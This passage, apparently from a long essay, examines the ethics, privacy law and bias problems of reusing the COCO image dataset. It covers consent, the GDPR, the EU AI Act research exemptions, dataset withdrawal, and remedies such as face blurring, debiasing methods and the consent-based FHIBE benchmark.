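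The same reasoning applies to a woman on a beach. She expects other bathers to see her, and perhaps to appear in the background of a stranger's holiday photographs. She has little reason to expect paid workers to describe her or researchers to label her emotions. Yet this can happen to people pictured in COCO. Five other datasets in Scheuerman and colleagues' sample reuse its images, for purposes ranging from detecting shadows to classifying emotions.

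The privacy scholar Michael Zimmer made a similar criticism in 2010. Researchers had released data from American students' Facebook profiles and defended this by saying the data were already public. Zimmer pointed out that some of the profiles may have been visible only to people at the same university. The research assistants who collected the data had that access, so what they could see was not necessarily public.

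Collecting pictures in one place can also remove a protection that people had when the pictures were scattered, which legal scholars call "practical obscurity". A face on page 40 of a stranger's album is technically public, but almost nobody will find it. A dataset that sorts pictures by content makes that face much easier to find.

Contextual integrity explains well why people object to uses of public pictures, but it helps less when the norms are unsettled. Flickr's users had no shared expectations about machine learning in 2005, and they still disagree. David Shamma, who helped create YFCC100M, told CNN that people expect such uses in general but don't expect the particular use they hear about. Earlier surveys reviewed by Scheuerman and colleagues found that people's views depend on the kind of data, who collects it and why. The two photographers fit this pattern. West objected to face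 recognition, while mikecogh, whose picture of distant fishermen is in an object-recognition dataset, was mostly curious.

### Is consent practicable, and is the risk small?

Obtaining consent from photographers is probably feasible even for hundreds of thousands of photographs, although one reply to these objections is that nobody could do it. If sending a message through Flickr and recording the answer took five minutes per photograph, the 59,144 photographs of people that Harvey checked would take about 4,900 hours, or 7% of the 70,000 hours that workers spent labelling COCO.

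The reply is much stronger for the people shown. A photographer of a street market can't name the shoppers, and tracking them down would itself invade their privacy. A dataset limited to people who answered would also leave out those who are hard to reach, which could worsen representation bias. Hong and colleagues add that consent is a weak safeguard even where it is possible, because people face too many requests to judge each one properly. But the people in the pictures still haven't agreed, so a dataset of strangers in public places needs some other justification, such as a valuable purpose and low risk. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a stricter view of face datasets, telling CNN that researchers should get explicit consent even when it is hard. Some makers of newer datasets do so.

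Letting people opt out is an easier alternative, but it works only for those who know that they are included. Nvidia, a chip company, offers removal from FFHQ, its dataset of 70,000 faces from Flickr. Harvey found that Nvidia had removed no pictures by 2022. Even if nobody had objected, the reason may be that they did not know about the dataset. The dataset still contained about 5,000 photographs that were no longer on Flickr. COCO also distributes copies of its images, so deleting a picture from Flickr does not remove it from COCO.

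The other reply is that people who appear incidentally face little risk. Many of them do appear too small to identify easily. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million images with faces, but most of these faces covered less than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20). COCO also contains many faces this small. The 2021 study of skin tone left out people whose bounding boxes covered fewer than 5,500 pixels. Even a standing person just above that limit might be 130 pixels tall, with a head less than 20 pixels high.

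But COCO also contains close portraits, and besides the face, the photographer's Flickr page may give a name, a date and a place that help identify someone. This creates a conflict between the permissions, because crediting photographers as the licences require makes that page easier to find. Harvey describes a similar "Catch-22" for face datasets, where the required credit puts a real name beside biometric data. People can also be demeaned without being identified, as when a COCO caption describes them with a slur. The risk is low for most background figures and higher for people who are prominent, partly undressed or in a sensitive situation. Researchers can, for example, exclude the higher-risk images from a study or choose not to reprint them.

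### What European law requires

In American privacy law, it is sometimes a defence that information was already public. California's privacy act exempts information that people have made public themselves or that has appeared in widely distributed media, and the act mainly covers larger businesses. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public information. It protects any information about an identifiable person, so Hong and colleagues conclude that a public Flickr photograph of someone is personal data.

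The GDPR also applies to people who did not collect the data. An organisation that downloads a dataset and decides how to use it becomes a "controller", with its own legal duties, and there is no minimum size. Researchers based in Europe therefore can't rely on the fact that an American team assembled COCO. As the law stood in 2025, their main duties were these:

- Have a lawful basis. Consent is only one of six. Another is a legitimate interest, such as research, which the controller must weigh against the effect on the people shown.
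- Use no more personal data than the purpose requires.
- Inform the people concerned. The law makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but the controller must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.
- Respect people's rights, such as the right to object or to have data deleted. The rules for research relax some of these duties but require safeguards in return.

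Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, including data that reveal racial origin or health, and biometric data used to identify someone. The law makes an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. This exception rarely applies to COCO, because the photographer, not the person shown, usually posted the picture. Someone who labels apparent skin tone to check COCO for bias may therefore face stricter rules than someone who only counts objects in the images.

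These duties may be modest for a small study. Suppose a student in Berlin downloads COCO to count how often umbrellas appear with dogs. The finished table contains no personal data, but the downloaded photographs do, so the GDPR applies while the student stores and processes them. The student could answer the same question with far less personal data by downloading only COCO's published labels.

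## Whether exploratory reuse without new collection needs ethical justification

A common defence of using COCO for exploratory research runs as follows:

1. The researchers collect nothing new, so the study has no human subjects.
2. Any wrong happened when someone else collected the photographs, and reusing them adds nothing to it.
3. Nobody deploys exploratory results, so biases in the data harm nobody.
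4. Therefore the researchers have no duty beyond citing the dataset.

Each premise is true of only some studies. Even if all three were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because researchers also owe their readers accurate results. A student who uses COCO's labels to count people in street markets will publish a figure that is too low, even if the study harms nobody in the pictures.

### Who counts as a human subject

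American research that a federal department conducts or supports must follow rules on human subjects. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher does either of the following:

- obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses or studies it
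- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information"

Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. It is also private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows who the person is or could readily find out.

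A study can have human subjects even if it collects no new data, as when someone analyses old medical records with names attached. Studies of COCO usually fall outside the definition of human-subjects research because the photographs were already public, not because they collect no new data. Calling the work exploratory makes no difference, since the definition of research includes development and testing that aim at generalizable knowledge.

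Some studies of private, identifiable information are exempt too. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, researchers can reuse such information without consent if it is publicly available, or if they record it in a way that does not readily reveal who the people are and do not contact or re-identify them. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* defines "publicly available" as accessible to anyone without special qualifications or permission. COCO meets this definition, but IBM's Diversity in Faces would not, because only verified researchers could get it.

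Falling outside these rules is weak evidence that a study is harmless. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* that the rules treat existing public data as carrying minimal risk, and that ethics boards may not consider effects on society beyond the study. A board could therefore approve a study whose main danger is what other people do with the results.

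The risk of identification can also grow. In *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, UMBC asks its researchers to contact its research office if merging public datasets might make people easier to identify. Under the federal definition, departments must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years. A person nobody could have named from a photograph in 2014 may become identifiable as face search improves.

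### Adding labels to old photographs

Labelling the skin tone or age of people in old photographs is a harder case, because the researcher creates new information about individuals. The federal definition includes information that a researcher "generates", but only if it is private and identifiable, which can vary between photographs. A woman marching in a street parade can hardly expect her appearance to be private, but a man asleep in a friend's living room has a stronger claim to privacy, even though the friend later put the picture on Flickr. Some people are also easier to identify than others, since the Flickr page for a picture may include a name.

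The exemptions don't clearly cover such labels, because the photographs are public but the labels do not exist until the researcher makes them. Recording the labels without names doesn't clearly solve the problem, because a label is useful only if it is linked to a particular person in a particular image, and anyone can look that image up. An ethics board could reasonably decide either way, so it is safer to obtain approval first, as Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky did before they collected their skin-tone labels.

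Skin-tone labels describe something that any viewer can already see, but they make it searchable. With the 2021 labels, a program can immediately pick out the 226 images of darker-skinned women, which someone would otherwise have to find by looking through thousands of photographs. This helps a researcher who wants to know whether captions treat these women fairly, and it would equally help someone who wants to build a race classifier. Andrews and colleagues add that a wrong label can cause psychological harm. The risk is greatest if researchers publish labels for individual people, and much smaller if they publish only totals.

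### Whether reuse adds to an earlier wrong

Suppose COCO's makers wronged some of the people in its photographs by including them without asking. Whether reuse makes this worse depends partly on what the new researcher does. If a hospital employee leaks patients' files, each stranger who reads one intrudes on the patient again, but someone who reads only a table of average ages computed from the files does not. Similarly, counting umbrellas in COCO barely affects the people holding them, but labeling those people's emotions or printing their portraits in a paper intrudes on them in a new way.

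A separate objection is that reuse makes researchers complicit, because someone who knowingly benefits from a wrong shares in it, even if the benefit causes no further harm. This objection is stronger when the original wrong was serious and clear. In COCO's case, it has some force for people photographed in embarrassing or intimate situations, but very little for a distant figure on a beach. It can't settle the matter alone, because it would forbid audits that might help the people concerned.

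The usual claim that one more download changes nothing is a poor excuse for reusing a dataset, even if it is true of nearly every download. Suppose a laboratory will build another dataset of 300,000 photographs collected without consent once 1,000 papers have used its last one. If a researcher has no idea how many papers have used it so far, their chance of writing the thousandth is about 1 in 1,000. Their paper will almost certainly make no difference, but on average it adds 300 photographs.

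This argument works only if use encourages more collection, and using COCO could instead discourage it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) found that most research communities keep creating new datasets but use them less than established ones. Another paper that uses COCO may therefore entrench COCO more than it encourages anyone to photograph new people. Less new collection is better for privacy, but continued reliance on COCO prolongs the influence of its biases.

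Copies pose a more concrete problem. Scheuerman and colleagues argue that people in datasets lose awareness of and control over their pictures as the pictures spread. They imagine an events photographer whose wedding and concert pictures end up in datasets for detecting faces, classifying gender and rating beauty. Neither the photographer nor the guests could trace all the copies, even if they learned about one. A student who downloads COCO and later deletes it adds little to this problem, but one who uploads a modified copy to another website creates a new source that may outlast the original.

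### Use after withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, show how much such copies matter. They read a sample of 946 papers that cite three datasets of faces or people, or versions derived from them. The makers of two of these datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in April 2019 after public criticism. MS-Celeb-1M is a face dataset from Microsoft, and DukeMTMC consists of video recorded on Duke University's campus for research on following people from camera to camera.

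| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset after withdrawal | Still on two file-sharing sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

The samples covered about a fifth of the papers, so the full totals for 2020 would be around 270 and 365 uses. Peng and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because they could not find every derived dataset. They found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, yet researchers kept using its footage, largely through derived datasets. The people who made and shared those datasets had kept the data in circulation.

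These figures don't show that researchers ignored a clear request to stop. Microsoft told reporters that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. Some later users may not have known about the withdrawals, and a researcher who checks only whether a download link works would not learn about them.

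Derived datasets also use old data for new purposes. Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues identified across the three datasets, 21 enabled an application that raised new ethical concerns, and seven added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness". One version of DukeMTMC contained cropped pictures of individuals, for testing whether software can recognise the same person in different views. It became much more popular than the original. Its makers could apparently produce it automatically from the existing labels, which took far less work than building a surveillance benchmark from scratch.

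Peng and colleagues distinguish blame from responsibility, which answers much of the second premise. A student who downloads COCO is not to blame for how its makers gathered the photographs. But the student decides whether to share another copy, add sensitive labels or print a stranger's portrait, and so is well placed to prevent some harm. This responsibility is small when the study is small, but it involves more than citing the dataset.

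### How a pilot result spreads

The claim that nobody deploys exploratory results is true of many studies. It is less reassuring in a field where researchers build on the same few datasets. Koch and colleagues examined papers from 2015 to 2020 on Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets researchers used. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a research community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one:

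G = [n ÷ (n − 1)] × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n² × mean use).

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of datasets. Suppose a community uses one dataset seven times and three others once each. The differences add up to 36 and the mean use is 2.5, so G is 4/3 × 36/80, or 0.60. The median for research tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After controlling for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

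In a related analysis, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses. Researchers often used datasets made for other tasks. These accounted for 72% of dataset use in the median computer vision task, compared with 27% in language processing. For image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested their systems on data designed for that task.

Koch and colleagues do not condemn this reuse. A community needs some agreement on tests to compare results, and borrowed data may suit the new task well. Their figures count uses in papers, not in products, but they show why an error in one popular dataset can affect many studies at once.

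A pilot study can affect people even if the researcher deploys nothing. Suppose a student tests two detectors on COCO to see whether either could count people at bus stops. Detector A has an average precision of 52.0 and detector B has 51.8, so the student recommends A, publishes the scores and uploads a trained version of A. Another laboratory then treats 52.0 as the baseline to beat, a start-up adapts the uploaded model to count shoppers, and a bus company reads the paper and designs its system around A. If A often misses people in one small group, its overall score will hardly reflect this, because that score averages 80 categories and "person" is only one of them. The missed detections may then affect bus passengers and shoppers.

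Peng and colleagues found 21 online code repositories containing models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset licensed only for non-commercial research. Eighteen of the repositories offered the models under licences that permit commercial use. This removed an obstacle for companies, though it doesn't prove that any of them used the models.

The third dataset they studied, Labeled Faces in the Wild, shows how the use of a research benchmark can change. Its makers released it in 2007 to test how well systems could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. In 2010, the best system was right 84.5% of the time, too low for most practical uses. By 2021, the figure was 99.9%. Only 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, the makers added a warning that the dataset could not show whether a system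 was suitable for commercial use.

An exploratory result can also do harm without being used in a product. Paullada and colleagues discuss research that tried to predict people's sexuality from photographs of their faces. A later audit found that such a model had picked up stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation. A published claim that faces reveal sexuality can encourage prejudice and attempts at surveillance even if nobody uses the model.

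None of these studies estimates how often a pilot ends up in a product, and most pilots probably don't. The third premise is strongest when the researcher keeps the model private, the result would be useless outside the study, or the task carries little risk. It is weakest when the researcher publishes a ready-to-use model that makes decisions about people.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

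European law draws a similar line between research and use. EU AI Act's *Article 2* contains two exemptions for research:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that someone has developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, including work towards a product, until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

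Under Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, a student who trains a captioning model on COCO and studies it on a university computer is exempt from the Act. The exemption ends if the student supplies the model to a company for use, because that counts as putting it into service. Testing a pedestrian detector on a public street may end the exemption sooner. Under Recital 25, research should in any event follow recognised ethical and professional standards. The exemption removes the Act's duties, but it does not mean that research needs no ethical justification.

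Publishing a model is the disputed case. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that uploading a model to a public website may count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. The exemption for scientific research would not apply to the upload, because it covers only putting a system into service. A university laboratory could respond that the Act's definition requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity" and that it has not undertaken one. Wernick and Meding acknowledge that the phrase is ambiguous. The European Commission has promised guidance on the research exemptions, according to a notice in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

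The dispute matters little for most exploratory work with COCO. The EU AI Act's heavier duties apply to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so they don't cover a system that counts fruit. Article 2 also exempts most systems released under open-source licences. A system that identifies people by their bodies or faces is more likely to count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

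The AI Act's research exemption doesn't remove duties under data protection law, which still governs photographs of identifiable people. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a 2026 amendment, Article 4a, which lets those who supply or use AI systems process sensitive data, such as racial origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. An independent academic who labels skin tone in COCO may not benefit, because the permission is for suppliers and users of AI systems and the study may fall outside the Act altogether.

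### The case for reuse

The objections so far show that reuse can need justification, and there is often a good one. Reusing COCO adds no new people to a dataset. Taking 5,000 new street photographs with four people in each would put up to 20,000 more people in a dataset without their agreement. *LAND* (2026), a review of datasets for brain-inspired computing, lists needing to collect less data among the main benefits of reuse.

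Labeling COCO took over 70,000 hours, about 35 years for one full-time worker, and few students or small laboratories could afford that. Koch and colleagues point out that shared datasets let well-funded institutions pay for them while others take part. This also gives those institutions great influence over what everyone studies, so Koch and colleagues call for funding to help poorer institutions make their own datasets. Until that happens, a rule against reuse would mostly exclude the researchers with the least money.

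Shared data also make results comparable. If one detector scores 60 on a laboratory's private photographs and another scores 55 on COCO, the first may have had easier pictures. Testing both on COCO rules out that explanation. With shared data, other people can repeat a study and find its mistakes.

The strongest argument for reuse is that bias audits require it. Researchers can't find out how COCO's caption writers describe darker-skinned people, or study the dataset's missing carrots and men labelled as snowboarders, without examining COCO itself. Even withdrawn data may be worth keeping for this purpose. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of a dataset of Boston house prices, which remains public so that people can study its social bias and check old results, although its use for other purposes is discouraged.

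Andrews and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers not to repurpose datasets for measuring fairness. COCO includes no information from the people shown, so an auditor has to guess their characteristics, and the guesses may be biased or harmful. They recommend collecting new data with consent and asking people to describe themselves. This is good advice for testing whether a detector works equally well for different groups. But a new dataset can't replace an audit of COCO itself, because it would contain different people and captions.

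Datasets built with fairness in mind are also scarce. Andrews and colleagues cite a survey that found only eight among 28 computer vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021. Most of those eight were themselves scraped from the web. Five focused on faces, so they were little help in testing software that outlines objects or locates joints.

Reusing COCO's photographs is harder to justify when the researcher has an option less intrusive than either reusing them or collecting new ones. Some questions need only the published labels, and others need only pictures without people. For tests that need pictures of people, a dataset whose subjects agreed to take part may be suitable. Avoiding the effort of looking for these alternatives is a poor reason to use strangers' photographs.

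### Four studies that use COCO

*Fairness and machine learning* (2021) discusses the harms of datasets and the remedies for them according to the role a dataset plays. Four hypothetical studies show how much that role matters, even when the researchers all download the same files.

| Study | What it does with the people shown | Main risk | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fruit | Ignores them | Inaccurate counts | An interesting question and a check of the labels |
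| Testing a captioner | Produces new descriptions of them | Demeaning or false captions, and a misleading score | A useful test, with care over what to publish |
| Auditing skin-tone gaps | Sorts them by appearance | Wrong or misused labels | A question about COCO itself, ethics review and limited access to the labels |
| Building a person tracker | Uses them to train a system for following others | Surveillance | A defensible purpose and limits on who can use the system |

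Counting fruit comes closest to meeting all three premises of the defence. The researcher can leave out every image with a labelled person and still have plenty of apples and bananas. The researcher's main remaining duty is to count accurately. COCO's annotators sometimes drew one outline around a whole bunch of bananas, so counting outlines can undercount the fruit.

Testing a captioner is nearly as easy to justify if the researcher publishes only average scores. Publishing every caption with its image number is riskier. If the model describes a man on a bench as drunk, the researcher has attached that claim to a photograph anyone can look up. The researcher also needs to interpret the scores carefully, because COCO's human-written captions sometimes guess a person's gender, and a model that repeats the guess will score better than one that writes "person".

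The skin-tone audit involves the most sensitive information, but its use of these particular photographs is easier to justify than the captioner test's. Its benefit depends on someone acting on the results, which the researcher can't guarantee. The audit would be much harder to defend if an earlier one had already answered the question, or if the researcher published the labels for anyone to download.

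The person tracker needs the most justification, even though it may add no labels to COCO and reveal nothing about the people in it. COCO contains still photographs, so it can train only the part that finds people in each frame. The researcher would need video to train or test the part that follows them. The people at risk are those somebody later tracks, who may not appear in COCO. Calling the project a pilot does little to protect them if the researcher releases the code or tries it in a railway station. The researcher should also ask whether the purpose requires tracking. A museum that wants to know when a gallery is crowded can count the people in each frame without following anyone from room to room.

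## Repairing, replacing and disclosing a biased dataset

No single remedy fixes every kind of fault in COCO. Correcting the labels can add objects that were missed, and resampling helps with rare categories, but neither removes slurs from the captions or obtains consent from the people photographed. Researchers can also audit the dataset, edit it, train models differently, switch to other data or disclose the remaining faults.

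### Auditing the images

An audit can reveal skews that nobody thought to look for. *REVISE* presents a free program that reports unusual patterns in the objects, people and places shown in a set of labelled images.

For each object category, the program measures how often it appears, how large its objects are, what appears with them and how much their scenes vary. To compare sizes, it ranks every labelled object by the share of the picture it fills and divides the ranking into five equal groups. If airplanes were typical, 20% of them would be in the group of largest objects. In COCO, 77% are, because more of the pictures show airplanes close up on the ground than far away in the sky. A detector trained on these pictures may be poor at finding distant airplanes.

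The program also suggests searches that could fill such gaps. Small airplanes in COCO often appear in pictures with surfboards, so it recommends searching for the two together. This could replace one skew with another, since many of the new pictures would show airplanes over beaches.

For people, the program measures how large and central they are and what surrounds them. To estimate whether a person is using an object or is merely near it, it calculates

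distance = (distance between their centres) ÷ √(person's area × object's area).

Dividing by the square root of the product of the two areas roughly corrects for distance from the camera. Suppose the centres of a person and a guitar are 0.3 picture widths apart. If the person fills 25% of the picture and the guitar 16%, the result is 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5. If they fill only 4% and 1%, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.02, or 15, because the same gap in the picture now represents a much greater real distance. On hand-labelled pictures of six kinds of object, a cut-off on this measure separated use from mere presence with 67% to 88% accuracy. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the team chose the cut-offs using the same pictures.

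The program combines locations with the other labels. Among the COCO photographs with a known location, 85.5% of images of lighter-skinned people and 58.2% of images of darker-skinned people came from North America and Europe. Adding only photographs of Black Americans would therefore improve the balance of skin tones, but photographs from Africa and South Asia would remain scarce.

An audit does not change the dataset. It requires labels for whatever it measures, including strangers' guesses about the skin tone of people in the images, and a person has to decide which patterns matter.

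### Editing the captions

The simplest way to remove slurs is to delete the captions that contain them. Only 0.40% of captions matched a list of profanities, and each image has five captions, so nearly every image would keep at least four and a model's accuracy should barely change. Someone would have to check the 1,691 matches for false alarms, which would take less than five hours at ten seconds each. This method would miss demeaning captions that use only ordinary words.

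Clearer instructions to annotators could reduce guesses about gender. *REVISE* examined COCO images in which the person was very small or a detector found no face. When captions gave such a person a gender, it was male in 77% of cases, which *REVISE* interprets as annotators treating "male" as the default. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because men appear in about 69% of all images whose captions give a gender. Even so, the paper sensibly advises dataset makers to give annotators clearer guidance and delete gender labels for people whose gender nobody could determine.

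New instructions help only with new captions. In existing ones, a researcher could change "man" to "person" wherever gender is unclear from the photograph. This would make some correct captions less specific, and the effect on models trained on the edited captions is unknown.

### Blurring faces

Blurring faces is meant to protect people who never agreed to be in a dataset. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) measured how it affects networks trained on the images. They ran a face detector on 1.43 million images and had workers correct the results, finding 562,626 faces in 17% of the images. They then trained 15 networks on the original images and again on blurred ones.

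Blurring reduced the share of images that the network identified correctly on its first guess by 0.7 percentage points on average. The share it identified correctly within its top five guesses fell by 0.4 points. This top-five share fell much more for objects that people hold or wear close to their faces, by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks.

Blurring lowers performance on COCO much more when the task is to find people. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) trained a model to locate people and their joints. They altered the training images in several ways but always tested on unaltered ones.

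| Change to people in the training images | AP for boxes | AP for joints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Faces covered in grey | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Faces replaced with synthetic ones | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Whole bodies blurred | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| Whole bodies replaced with synthetic ones | 24.0 | 15.6 |

The model had probably learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person, which didn't help with unblurred test images. The ImageNet team avoided this mismatch by blurring the test images too. But the mismatch alone can't explain the loss, because Hukkelås and Lindseth found almost no loss in a similar test on street scenes, where faces are tiny. COCO's faces are larger and more often turned towards the camera.

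The effect of blurring faces depends on the task. According to *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023), an image generator trained on COCO with blurred faces scored 5.0 points lower on how well its pictures matched a requested layout. *Privacy Blur* (2025) reported a negligible loss for a model that matches images with text, trained on 2.1 billion pairs and tested mainly on recognising objects. Blurring would probably make little difference to a study of fruit or furniture, but it would noticeably affect a study of posture.

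Blurring also protects people less than it seems to. Friends may recognise someone by their clothes, build or tattoos, and Andrews and colleagues cite experiments in which software re-identified people with hidden faces at rates better than chance. Face detectors may also miss some groups more often, which would leave those groups less protected. Synthetic faces preserve more accuracy than blurring, but they may not match the originals in age or skin tone, which could invalidate the labels an audit relies on.

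### Changing how a model trains

Balancing the numbers of men and women doesn't remove gender cues, which are spread through whole scenes. Another approach is to keep the images unchanged and discourage the model from relying on such cues. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods of this kind.

Their main score is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land. Its four groups are the combinations of bird type and background. If a model's accuracy on these groups is 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%, its average across groups is 87.5% but its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

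The table gives this score for seven of the methods. In the CelebA test, the model has to recognise blond hair, which goes with one gender 90% of the time. In UrbanCars, it has to recognise a type of car when both the background and a nearby object are misleading.

| Method | Needs labels for the bias | CelebA | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAdd | Yes | 89.0 | 94.0 | 84.6 |
| Domain Independent | Yes | 84.9 | 91.6 | 86.1 |
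| GroupDRO | Yes | 48.9 | 66.4 | 20.0 |
| MAVias | No | 84.9 | 95.9 | 80.8 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.7 | 90.9 | 72.5 |
| Debian | No | 49.2 | 94.7 | 49.0 |
| SoftCon | No | 34.3 | 47.0 | 34.7 |

BAdd and Domain Independent are the two most consistent methods that use bias labels. BAdd supplies the misleading information separately during training, so the main network is less likely to learn it. Domain Independent trains a separate output for each value of the bias, such as each gender. MAVias comes close to them without bias labels. It uses other models to describe each image and pick out details irrelevant to the task, then penalises reliance on those details.

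A method's success on one dataset does not reliably predict its success on another. Debian ranked second of the 12 methods on Waterbirds but tenth on CelebA. Some low scores may also reflect poor tuning, because Sarridis and colleagues mostly used the settings that each method's inventors had recommended.

The comparison ranks the methods but does not show how much any of them helps, because it includes no scores for an ordinarily trained model. It also did not include COCO. Each image in these tests has one correct label, and most of the tests involve one or two known biases, while a COCO image may contain many objects, each with its own usual surroundings. A researcher who tries one of these methods on COCO should therefore also train an ordinary model and compare the two models on objects outside their usual surroundings.

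### Replacing photographs of strangers

None of these remedies obtains anyone's consent, which Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) was designed to do. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Everyone shown signed a consent form covering public release and the use of biometric data. The data suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Software painted out bystanders, and people checked the results.

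The participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a picture. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony then has 30 days to release a new version and email every user asking them to delete the old one. This is a stronger right than IBM offered with Diversity in Faces, but it depends on users' cooperation and can't undo research or software that already exists.

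FHIBE's detailed labels help researchers find the causes of errors. Face-verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles. Person detectors did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but on lighter-skinned people in another dataset, FACET. When the researchers used only FHIBE images that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. A gap measured on one dataset may therefore reflect how people are posed in it.

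The team also tested two older general models. CLIP chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". COCO's caption writers also used neutral words more often for men, but this doesn't show that CLIP learned the pattern from them. When asked what crime someone had committed, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

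### Can FHIBE replace COCO for training?

FHIBE's terms forbid using it to train models, except to detect or reduce bias. It would also be a poor substitute for COCO, since it has under a tenth as many images as COCO's training set and was not designed to train models to recognise COCO's 80 categories. Its photographs also vary less, scoring 69.6 on a measure of visual variety called the Vendi score, compared with 86.2 for COCO, partly because people in FHIBE tend to stand near the centre of the frame.

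FHIBE is not a representative sample of the world either. Xiang and colleagues report that 44.7% of its images come from Africa and 6.0% from North America, compared with an estimated 3.0% and 48.3% for COCO. This mix suits tests that compare groups, but a model's average score on FHIBE would not show how well the model works for the world's population. FHIBE also excludes children, whom some detectors miss more often than adults.

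A dataset of 328,000 photographs, the size of COCO, would cost nearly $10 million if collected with consent at the rate Sony paid. Sony spent about $308,500 on 28,703 photographs and kept 10,318, or roughly $30 for each one kept. Checks, legal advice and software cost it another $450,000, not counting staff time. Photographs without people are much cheaper. Those in GeoDE, a dataset of everyday objects, cost $1.08 each. A cheaper replacement for COCO could therefore combine many photographs of objects with a smaller set of photographs of people who consented.

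### When more data means more exposure

Adding photographs of under-represented people can make a model more accurate for them, but it can also expose them further, a problem Xiang and colleagues call "hypervisibility". A group that already faces heavy surveillance may gain little from a system that recognises its members more reliably. Andrews and colleagues describe an attempt to fix racial bias by seeking out homeless people of colour, and a study that trained software to distinguish Uyghur faces from Korean and Tibetan ones. Participants in the second study had consented, but their consent could not protect other Uyghurs from the resulting technology.

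This objection is strong for face recognition but weaker for a system that helps a car avoid pedestrians, because the greater danger to a pedestrian is that the system misses them. Sometimes new pictures are unnecessary. Xiang and colleagues traced the face-verification errors to hairstyles, and they suggest making the models handle different hairstyles better instead of collecting more faces from the affected group.

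Paying people can also encourage fraud. FHIBE's suppliers offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to submit someone else's picture. After removing suspicious images, the team searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14, whom they removed from the dataset. If the rate is the same among the people they didn't check, about 55 more may have pictures online. Some people in FHIBE may therefore not have agreed to be there, though an online picture doesn't prove fraud, because people could submit photographs they had already posted.

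### Disclosing what remains

A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, creation, contents and recommended uses. In their unusually frank datasheet for FHIBE, Hutiri and Hoag warn that older and lighter-skinned people are under-represented, that anonymity is not guaranteed and that someone could misuse the pictures to make deepfakes. The datasheet also prohibits certain uses, such as testing emotion recognition.

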